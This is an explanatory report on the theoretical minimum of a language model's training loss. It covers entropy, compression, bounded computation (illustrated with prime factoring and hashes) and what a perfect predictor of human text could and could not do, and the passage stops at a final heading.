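# Capabilities of a model that reaches the theoretical minimum of its training loss

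## What is a training loss, and why is its minimum above zero?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In the first stage of training, it processes a very large collection of documents and, at each point, assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training loss measures how bad these predictions are. The loss falls as developers use more data, more computation and larger networks, but it cannot reach zero because human writing is not fully predictable. Even someone who knew everything relevant about a half-finished sentence would often be unsure of the next word. The lowest value the loss can take is its theoretical minimum. This report is about what a model that reached that minimum could do, and what it would still be unable to do.

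Forecasters of AI progress care about the answer because the loss is unusually predictable. Fitted formulas called scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size, data and computation, often before anyone has trained it. No comparable formula predicts when a model will be able to run a laboratory. So forecasters look for a value of the loss that corresponds to an important ability, and the minimum is an obvious candidate. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a paper from the research group Epoch. They assume that if no judge can tell a model's output from the work of human experts, the model must be at least as competent as those experts. They use the remaining distance to the minimum to estimate how hard it would be to tell the two apart. The minimum also matters for how fast AI could advance beyond human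 level, since it may limit what this kind of training can achieve.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People keep coining new words, so no list of whole words could be complete, and developers build a vocabulary of frequent chunks of text instead. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of which are complete words.

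The network takes some preceding text, called the context, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

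Training uses the same probabilities but compares them with a real document. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the document continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A model that had given the right token a probability of 1 would pay nothing, and as the probability of the right token approaches zero the penalty grows without limit. The training loss is the average of these penalties over all T positions in the text:

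loss = −(1/T) × Σ log (probability given to the actual next token)

This quantity is usually called the cross-entropy loss. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower this loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answers are already in the text.

Many kinds of knowledge and skill help a model predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last token of a sentence such as "The square root of 4 is 2" well takes some arithmetic, and that predicting the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about literature. Scott Alexander, in the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, adds that knowing what task shaped a network reveals little about how the network works inside. His example is a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where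 a line of text will break. The study found that the model tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare quantities. This mechanism developed during training, without anyone designing it, because it lowered the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a story reads "She put the kettle on and made a pot of", and only three tokens can follow. Of the texts that might begin this way, 70% continue with "tea", 20% with "coffee" and 10% with "soup". A model that has not quite learned these frequencies assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The calculations below use base-2 logarithms, which give the penalty in bits.

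| Next token | True probability | Model's probability | Penalty for a predictor using the true probabilities | Penalty for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| Average, weighted by the true probabilities | | | 1.16 | 1.28 |

The 1.16 bits are the entropy of the next token: the average unpredictability that remains for someone who already knows the true probabilities. The 1.28 bits are the model's loss. The difference of 0.12 bits is the reducible loss, which further training could in principle remove. Its name in information theory is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, and the relation always holds:

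cross-entropy = entropy + Kullback–Leibler divergence

The model does better than the ideal predictor whenever coffee or soup appears, but it does worse overall because tea appears much more often.

Could some other set of guesses get below 1.16? A bolder model, which gave tea 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, would average 1.40 bits. One that hedged completely, with a third for each, would average 1.58. A model that was certain of tea would have an infinite loss the first time the story mentioned coffee. In fact nothing beats the true probabilities, and the proof is short. For any positive number x, the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Write p for the true probability of a token and q for the model's, put x = q/p, and average over the tokens with the true probabilities as weights:

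Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the entropy minus the model's loss. So the loss is never below the entropy, and it equals the entropy only if the model gives every token exactly its true probability. The minimum is therefore above zero, except for text in which the context always determines the next token.

A model at the minimum is therefore calibrated, meaning that among the continuations to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training pushes models towards calibration even well short of the minimum. One can multiply the probabilities of all outputs that a model rates above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If that would lower the loss, the model has not reached even a local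 minimum, and training would tend to make the change.

With real text nobody knows the true probabilities. Researchers can measure a model's loss, which gives an upper bound on the entropy, but they cannot read off how much of that loss is reducible. Scaling laws offer an indirect estimate. The version that Barnett and Besiroglu use, taken from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

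where N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the network, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss. Whether E really is the entropy of the text is a separate matter. A predictor that sees more context, or has more computation to spend, may face a lower floor, so "the minimum" can mean several different things.

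The Kullback–Leibler divergence also measures how quickly a judge can tell real text from the model's output, which is why the reducible loss interests forecasters. Suppose a judge who knows both sets of probabilities in the kettle example sees a series of independent draws and has to decide whether they come from real stories or from the model. If they come from real stories, each draw moves the logarithm of the judge's odds towards the right answer by 0.085 on average, which is the divergence of 0.12 bits expressed in natural logarithms. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or about 4.6, so the judge needs about 54 draws. Halving the reducible loss would double that number. Text is not a series of independent draws, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a process whose statistics stay constant over time, which they acknowledge is false but think may be a useful approximation.

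A gap that looks negligible per token can therefore be large over a document. A reducible loss of 0.1 per token, measured in natural logarithms, adds up to 100 over a thousand tokens. The true distribution then gives a typical passage of that length about e^100 times the probability that the model gives it.

### Nats, bits, tokens and characters

Published losses come in different units, so comparing them directly can be misleading. A loss is in nats if it is computed with natural logarithms and in bits if it is computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits. In nats, the kettle example has an entropy of 0.80, a loss of 0.89 and a reducible loss of 0.085.

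People who train models mostly report nats per token, while the older literature on the entropy of English uses bits per character. To convert:

bits per character = nats per token × 1.443 ÷ characters per token

The number of characters per token depends on the vocabulary and on the text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, find averages of four to five, and 4.79 for the open model OLMo 2 on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. At 4.79 characters per token, one nat per token is about 0.30 bits per character, so a loss of 2 nats per token is about 0.60 bits per character. The same loss would be 0.72 bits per character with four-character tokens and 0.58 with five-character tokens. This difference is large enough to matter when two models use different vocabularies, so Scheibner and colleagues compare their four models per character.

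In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of written English by having people guess the next letter of a text. Training a language model amounts to the same exercise on a much larger scale, except that the model assigns probabilities instead of making single guesses.

### Prediction as compression

Shannon's theory also ties the loss to the size of a compressed file, through a method called arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes it step by step. The method starts with the numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the kettle example, tea gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5, coffee 0.5 to 0.8, and soup 0.8 to 1. If the next word in the story is coffee, the method keeps only the stretch from 0.5 to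 0.8 and divides it in the same way for the following token. At the end of the text a very narrow interval remains, and any number inside it identifies the whole text. A recipient with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text without error.

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens. Specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, which is the sum of the model's penalties. Tea takes one bit and coffee takes 1.74. So a lower loss means a smaller file, almost exactly bit for bit. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that the average length is at most the entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus 2 bits. Those 2 bits are for the entire text, however long it is. Shannon proved in 1948 that no reversible code can average fewer bits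 than the entropy, which is another way to see why the average loss can't fall below it.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The standard program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size, or to 48.1% when limited to chunks of 2,048 bytes. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9% using chunks of the same size. Neither shrank random data, which has no pattern to exploit. These figures leave out the model itself. Stored at two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, so for a single gigabyte of text, including the model makes the total 14 times the size of the original. The 8.9% is useful as a measure of how well the model predicts the text.

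In the other direction, Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient compressor yields an equally good next-token predictor if the compressor preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs. Without that condition, the result can fail. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies), an efficient program can compress some sources of data down to their entropy, while every efficient next-token predictor stays above the entropy by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A predictor with limited computation may therefore be unable to reach the entropy.

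### Base models and reward-trained models

Everything so far concerns a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Such a model continues a document. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, notes that it "does not answer you", and it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. To make an assistant, developers first train the base model on examples of instructions with good responses, still using the cross-entropy loss. They then use reward training, also called reinforcement learning, to raise a score, which might be based on people's preferences between two answers or on whether code passes its tests. A model can score well without matching the probabilities of human text, and models do drift away from them. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well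 calibrated and the reward-trained version was less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with calibration getting worse even where accuracy improves. Nearly all the assistants people use have had reward training, so the prediction loss and its minimum describe the base models they were made from, and the assistants only indirectly.

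## Which minimum is meant?

The phrase "minimum of the training loss" has at least four meanings, and models that reached the minimum in different senses could have little in common.

| Minimum | Definition | What a model there would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set minimum | Lowest loss on one fixed collection of documents | It may have memorised the documents and learned nothing else |
| Entropy of the process | Lowest average loss on new text, with unlimited computation | It gives every next token its true probability, however much calculation that takes |
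| Bounded minimum | Lowest average loss on new text, within a given budget of computation | It predicts as well as any program that runs within the budget |
| Fitted constant | The value E that a scaling law approaches for one architecture and dataset | It is the best that one family of models would do, if the formula holds that far |

### Memorising a training set

A training set is finite, so in principle one could count how often each token follows each context. Thrampoulidis, in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which a large collection might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" at different frequencies. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly for every context has the lowest possible loss on the collection. That loss is the empirical entropy of the collection, and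 it is zero if every context has only one continuation. Real documents come close to this, because a few dozen tokens into a document, the exact sequence so far has usually occurred nowhere else in the collection and so has only one continuation.

This minimum is usually far below the entropy of the process that produced the text. A random password that appears once in the collection adds nothing to the loss of a model that has memorised it, although nobody could have predicted the password.

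Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, prove that a model needs roughly as many parameters to memorise everything as the number of distinct contexts multiplied by the size of the vocabulary. Each context can have its own frequency for every token, and the model needs about one parameter per frequency. They also prove that this many parameters, up to a constant factor, is enough for a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, even if it has a single layer. In their construction, attention, which combines information from different positions in the context, turns each distinct context into a distinct number. A hidden layer turns those numbers into linearly independent vectors, and solving a system of linear equations then gives the weights of the last layer. The construction doesn't rely on any property of language, and it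 works just as well if a simple weighted average of the tokens replaces attention.

Madden and colleagues tested the result on the first ten tokens of up to 1,000 short stories. The largest set had 2,637 distinct contexts. They trained small one-layer transformers of eight different widths and checked which ones reached a loss within 1% of the empirical entropy. The number of parameters required grew roughly in line with the number of contexts, which suggests that ordinary training finds a memorising solution almost as soon as the model is large enough to have one. For a trillion distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives about 10^17 parameters. That figure is for the worst case, in which the frequencies have no pattern, so real text presumably needs far fewer.

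A model that reaches the minimum on its training set may still predict other text badly. Thrampoulidis studies a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. If the representations of the contexts are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, training can approach the minimum through infinitely many settings of the weights. It never quite gets there, because the network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the weights keep growing. These settings make the same predictions on the training set but can make different ones for a sentence outside it. This is why developers measure the loss on text that the model has not yet seen. When training passes through the data only once, the loss on each new batch is already such a measurement, because it is computed before the model adjusts to that batch.

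### The entropy of the process

For new text, the floor is the entropy of the process that produces it. This assumes that such a process exists, with a definite probability for every token after every context. Madden and colleagues prove that these probabilities, if they exist, determine exactly one distribution over infinite sequences of tokens, so the entropy is at least well defined. They also acknowledge that language doesn't really work this way, because what an author writes can depend on things outside the text, such as flowers at the side of the road. The entropy would be lower for a predictor that could see the flowers than for one that sees only the text.

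Entropy does not depend on how hard the probabilities are to calculate. If the context determines the next token, the entropy of that token is zero, even if computing the token would take longer than the age of the universe.

In principle, a predictor could approach this floor without being given the true probabilities. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method for this, now called Solomonoff induction. It uses every computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so that shorter programs count more. As the text comes in, the method raises the weight of programs that predicted it well and lowers the weight of the others. Its prediction for the next token is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

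Suppose some program of K bits computes the true probabilities. The weighted average then gives any text at least 2^−K times its true probability, because that program alone contributes this much. So the total penalty exceeds the perfect predictor's by at most K bits, however long the text is. If the program were a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the excess over ten trillion tokens would average less than 0.001 bits per token. No computer can calculate the weighted average exactly, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can identify them all. Solomonoff induction is useful as a definition of ideal learning from data, and it shows how much that ideal depends on unlimited computation.

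### Two primes and their product

Suppose each line of a long list gives the product of two random prime numbers, then the smaller prime, then the larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses lists like this in an argument about prediction and intelligence, and they also show how far apart two minima can be. The table gives the penalty in bits for one line when each prime is 1,024 bits long (about 308 decimal digits).

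| Number on the line | Predictor with unlimited computation | Predictor that cannot factor |
|---|---|---|
| Product | about 2,026 | about 2,040 |
| Smaller prime | 0 | about 1,013 |
| Larger prime | 0 | almost 0 |

The product determines both primes, so their entropy given the product is zero. An unlimited predictor factors the product and gives the correct digits a probability of 1. A predictor that cannot factor it has to treat the smaller prime as random. There are about 2^1013.5 primes of this length, so the loss on the smaller prime is about 1,013 bits, or 3.3 bits per digit, nearly the same as for random digits. The predictor could reduce this by a bit or two by using the product's approximate size and the fact that this is the smaller prime. The larger prime then adds almost no loss, because the predictor can easily divide the product by the smaller prime.

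The order of the numbers affects only the predictor that cannot factor, whose total loss is about 1,000 bits higher when the product comes first. If each line gave the primes first and the product last, both predictors would have a loss of about 2,026 bits on the primes and none on the product, since multiplication is also easy.

Hashes work in a similar way. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, say 256 bits, and a good one is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose a list gives a hash and then the random 100-bit password that produced it. Almost certainly no other 100-bit password has the same hash, so the entropy of the password given the hash is practically zero. A predictor that cannot reverse the hash still has a loss of 100 bits on the password. If the password came first, the predictor could compute the hash and have no loss on it. If the list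 contained four-digit PINs instead, even a modest program could hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for the match.

### What a budget of computation buys

The PINs and the passwords differ only in how much computation the predictor would need. The bounded minimum accounts for this difference because it is the lowest average loss that any program can reach within a given budget. It is never below the entropy of the process, and it falls or stays the same as the budget grows.

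*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis factored with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second such record in 16 days and that the computation ran on idle graphics processors. According to *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026), Claude helped to coordinate the computing capacity, and the factoring used no new algorithm. For a list made from primes of this size, a predictor with enough computing budget for a similar run on every line would save about 439 bits per line. A language model that spends a fraction of a second on each token has a far smaller budget.

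Better algorithms can lower the loss without a larger compute budget, and one already has for the list of 1,024-bit primes. In 1996 Don Coppersmith published an efficient way to complete a factorisation when the leading half of one prime's digits is known. A language model receives the digits one at a time, so a predictor that used Coppersmith's method would incur loss on little more than the first half of the smaller prime, reducing the total from 1,013 bits to just over 500. Nobody has proved that a fast program can't remove the remaining bits. Shor's algorithm would remove them on a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

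The same thing has now happened to other problems in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics behind these methods and, as the companies point out, were there all along. Their discovery therefore changed the lowest loss that anyone knows how to reach on data encrypted in these ways, but not the lowest loss that any program could reach. People who estimate a bounded minimum can only estimate the lowest loss that anyone knows how to reach, and a new discovery may lower it at any time.

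The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms. The new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) also distinguishes the discovery from Anthropic's earlier theoretical results, which concern lattice problems. RSA-2048, an encryption standard whose keys are products of two 1,024-bit primes, seems not to have been broken. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that cites two people familiar with the matter. If they are right, still no one knows how to build a predictor that does better than chance on the leading digits of the smaller prime.

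### Measuring information for a limited observer

Shannon's entropy does not account for computation, so researchers have proposed measures that do. Cryptographers use several kinds of pseudoentropy. Under one definition, a source counts as random if no efficient test can distinguish it from a source whose entropy really is high. Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed another measure, V-entropy, which is the lowest average penalty that any model in a chosen family can reach. This makes it close to the bounded minimum. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that V-entropy limits the computation for running a model but not for finding it, so the best model in the family might be one that no feasible amount of training would produce.

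Their alternative puts training and running under a single time limit T. Consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and can also generate samples, within T steps. Among these, choose the program P* that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

For P*, the second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which is the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with this much computation. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity, S_T (from "epistemic complexity"). It measures how much structure such an observer can extract from the data. H_T can be higher than the bounded minimum, because a shorter program can have a smaller sum of the two terms even if its loss is slightly higher. For typical datasets the program is tiny compared with the random part, so H_T should be close to the bounded minimum.

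Pseudorandom number generators show why the time limit matters. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length), the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output, while the epiplexity is close to a constant. This means the output looks almost entirely random to such an observer and contains almost nothing it can learn. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

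Finzi and colleagues also prove that order matters, as it does in the prime list, for any function that is easy to compute, hard to reverse and gives each input a different output. A limited observer's total loss is higher when it predicts the output first and then the input than when it predicts them in the opposite order. They also found this gap in real transformers, using a cellular automaton called rule 30, in which each cell in a row is on or off and takes its next value from itself and its two neighbours. The loss reached the Shannon entropy when a transformer predicted the row after eight steps from the starting row, but stayed above it when transformers predicted the starting row from the final one.

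Epiplexity also distinguishes datasets that are merely noisy from those with structure a model can learn. Finzi and colleagues trained models on three automata whose rules are equally short, this time running each for 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the loss quickly fell to its floor. Rule 30's output was effectively random to the models, and they made no progress. Rule 54 produces moving structures that collide and interact, and the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of them. The area between the loss curve and its final value gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, and it was by far the largest for rule 54.

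So the minimum loss is a poor measure of how much a model had to learn to reach it. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves before the final position, and the second gave them after it. The second format is harder because the model has to work out how the position came about, and models trained on it had a higher loss. But after further training on the new task of judging which side is ahead, they were significantly more accurate than models trained on the first format. The two groups did equally well on chess puzzles.

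### The constant in a scaling law

Researchers estimate E, the constant term of a scaling law, by training models of many sizes, fitting the formula to their losses and extrapolating. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 nats per token. E is the only one of the four minima with a numerical estimate for large language models, and forecasters often treat it as the entropy of text.

The two would be equal if the models could represent the true probabilities, if training found them, and if the formula stayed accurate at every scale. There are reasons to doubt each condition. A model with a limited context cannot use information outside it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps for each token, and some calculations need more sequential steps. Larger networks might overcome this limit in some cases, but a formula fitted to smaller ones would not necessarily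 predict this.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how such a fit could go wrong. They gave a model the starting row of a rule 30 automaton with some of its 32 cells hidden, and trained it to predict the row four steps later. The loss eventually reached its theoretical floor, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Someone who had seen only the smaller training runs could easily have overestimated the floor.

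The prime list is a more extreme case. No language model can factor a 2,048-bit number, so a scaling law fitted to models trained on that list would level off well above the entropy. Its "irreducible" loss would include hundreds of bits per line for the smaller prime, which has zero entropy given the product.

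## What would a perfect predictor of human text be able to do?

A perfect predictor, which gives every next token its true probability, can be more capable than the people whose writing it was trained on. What people write depends on what happened around them, what they measured and what their computers printed out. To predict their writing as well as possible, a model has to take all of this into account, including the parts the writers did not understand.

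### From text to the world

In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist at the time, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that a model that fully captures the statistics of text has to work out what in the world produces them, including people's thoughts and feelings.

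In a similar argument, the post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* considers a future language model, GPT-N. Its author, Cleo Nardo, argues that to model internet text perfectly, GPT-N would have to model the whole causal process behind the text, including everything that people interact with. Nardo suggests imagining that the universe wrote the internet, with humans as "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard".

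A more formal version of the argument has three premises. First, if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. Second, language itself models reality, in the sense that "dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Third, a language model models language. So a language model models reality, and some proponents conclude that as its loss approaches the minimum, it approaches a general intelligence far above the human level.

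The premise about X, Y and Z is false as it stands. A spelling checker models English text, and English text contains a great deal of medicine, but the spelling checker knows no medicine because it models the wrong features of the text. For a perfect predictor the premise can be repaired. Suppose that some fact about the world affects which token comes next, and that the context contains a clue to this fact. A predictor that ignores the clue will on average have a higher loss than one that uses it, and the difference is

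H(next token | rest of context) − H(next token | rest of context and clue)

where H is the entropy. This quantity, called the conditional mutual information, is zero only if the clue makes no difference to the probabilities. A perfect predictor therefore uses every informative clue in the context, whether or not any person has ever noticed it.

Text is only partly a model of reality. Much of it is fiction, error or deceit, and a perfect predictor has to predict that too. If an author would write down a wrong value, the predictor has to give that value a high probability. It therefore needs to model what writers believe as well as the world. It needs to model the world only where the world affects the text, so claims that it would have to model the entire Earth go too far.

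A perfect predictor satisfies the third premise by definition, though a model that has only memorised its training set might not. The conclusion also covers only behaviour. Correct probabilities are not evidence of how a model computes them, since an impossibly large lookup table would give the same ones. But someone who wants a diagnosis or a chess move needs only the prediction.

Sutskever also suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would do. Reaching the minimum loss doesn't imply that the model could answer correctly, because no such person has written anything and the loss only measures predictions of existing text.

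### Chess engines and experiments

Nardo's main example is a collection of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Even if a person uploaded the games, predicting the moves as well as possible requires working out what Stockfish would play. Anyone could then use the model as a chess engine by giving it the first moves of a game labelled as Stockfish against Stockfish and playing the moves it predicts. If the context identifies the program's version and settings, the moves are almost fixed, because the same search on the same position normally gives the same result. The main uncertainty is the choice of opening and how far the program searched, since a faster computer or an extra second of searching can change its move.

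Nardo does not claim that a real network could learn this. The closest experiment is in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of possible moves. Without search, the best one reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish's rating was 3652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), though on a different scale. The same paper puts an OpenAI language model from 2023 at about 1700, roughly the level of a club player. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per move cannot repeat Stockfish's whole search, so its bounded minimum is probably well above the entropy of the games.

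A reader of Nardo's post adds the results sections of scientific papers as another example of text the model would have to predict. If people could predict these results, they would not have needed to run the experiments. The methods section usually comes first, and together with the laws of nature it may largely determine whether there is an effect and in which direction. Measurement noise, the particular sample and unrecorded details leave the exact figures uncertain. The predictor can also use clues unrelated to nature. For instance, journals prefer positive results, so the fact that a paper was published makes a positive result more likely.

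*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimates how much of a machine learning experiment's outcome is predictable. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds to measure how much the scores varied by chance. Always guessing the previous score gives an average error of 0.608, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Someone who knew each experiment's true average would still have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures, so much of what they get wrong is predictable in principle.

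*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the effect of a proposed change to a machine learning program. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the outcomes.

The natural sciences look harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from late 2025 and earlier answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts knew which results they could predict, with accuracy rising from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they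 rated the questions. These scores don't show how predictable the results that experts couldn't predict are, because a perfect predictor could use regularities that the experts don't know. These tests also used reward-trained assistants, so they don't measure the prediction loss itself.

### Patients, news, textbooks and conversations

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with an example about a disease that nobody understands. Doctors can record that a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever without having any theory of the disease. A predictor that sees the case history up to the cough has to predict what happens next, and to do this as well as possible it has to learn how the disease works, at least insofar as this affects patients' recorded symptoms. The context might determine the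 usual order of symptoms and their rough timing, but the patient's unrecorded exposures and much of the patient's biology stay uncertain.

AGI Friday adds that such a model could predict which medicine will help, but this follows less directly than it seems. If doctors give a certain drug mostly to the sickest patients, then the words "we started the drug" make death more likely in the next paragraph, even if the drug works. A perfect predictor would reproduce this pattern. It may well separate the drug's effect from the doctors' reasons for prescribing it somewhere in its calculation, but its continuation of an ordinary case history would not isolate that effect.

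In news reports, a few words are much harder to predict than the rest. Once the first sentence names the winner of an election, much of what follows is predictable: the margin is roughly what the polls suggest, and the loser's party gives its familiar explanations. Just before the winner's name, a perfect predictor needs the probability that each candidate won, so it must be as good a forecaster as the context and its knowledge of the world allow. The same reader of Nardo's post mentions records of stock prices, where zero loss would take extraordinary ability. The minimum loss there is above zero, however. Prices already reflect most public information, so a perfect predictor that sees only public text would probably remain quite unsure of the next movement. Current systems are also some way from the limit in forecasting. According to *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a global prediction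 system, AI forecasters now beat the general public in open tournaments and are about level with active human forecasters, but still trail the top professional teams.

Specialist textbooks are more predictable. The statement of an exercise usually determines its answer, so a perfect predictor has to solve the exercise to predict the answer section. The author's notation, choice of examples and occasional misprints are harder to predict. Predicting each textbook requires only what its author knew, but the training text contains textbooks in every subject. Another reader of Nardo's post points out that a system that matched every expert in their own field would already be far more capable than any single human.

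Predicting conversations between named experts requires reasoning that no earlier text contains. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a student who asks a physics professor a new question. The professor thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer, a model has to work out how the professor will understand the question and what they will conclude, which requires reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor does. This holds if the model gives the substance of the answer a high probability and the answer did not already follow from something the professor had published. The professor's name helps the model predict the answer because it points to their earlier writing and way of thinking, but the exact wording and whether the professor will make a mistake remain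 uncertain.

### Working out who is writing and what the task is

Most documents don't come with a label that says who wrote them, how much the author knew or what the text is for. A perfect predictor has to infer this from the text, and probability theory fixes how. Let θ stand for one possible combination of hidden facts about the document. The true probability of the next token is an average over all the possibilities:

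P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | context, θ) × P(θ | context)

The last factor is the weight of each possibility. After each token, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its possibility gave to that token, then rescales the weights to add up to one, much as in Solomonoff induction. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof that the weighted average of the possibilities' predictions minimises the cross-entropy loss for any kind of network.

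Suppose a list begins "Egypt – Cairo, Japan – Tokyo, Australia –", and that 80% of lists like this give capitals and 20% give largest cities. The first two entries fit both kinds equally well, so they don't change these probabilities. Suppose also that 5% of the people who list capitals wrongly believe that Australia's is Sydney. A perfect predictor then gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and Sydney 0.24. If the list continues with Sydney, the probability that it gives largest cities rises to 0.20/0.24, or 83%. If the next country is Turkey, the predictor gives Istanbul 83% and Ankara 17%, leaving further mistakes aside. A predictor that kept the original probabilities would give Istanbul only 20%, and its loss on that word would be 1.3 bits higher on average.

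A perfect predictor can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they were surprised to find that large language models could do it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie et al. (2021) argue that the ability comes from learning to predict documents. A training document usually sticks to one subject and purpose, and a model has to infer both to predict the text well. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, the same inference picks out what they have in common. Xie et al. proved that this works for a simplified kind of training text, even though a prompt made of examples does not look like a normal document.

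A perfect predictor would also account for the writer's likely skill. If a physics question is full of basic misunderstandings and comes from a forum where most answers are wrong, the model would predict a wrong answer, even if it could predict the right one in a different document.

### A comparison with a known optimum

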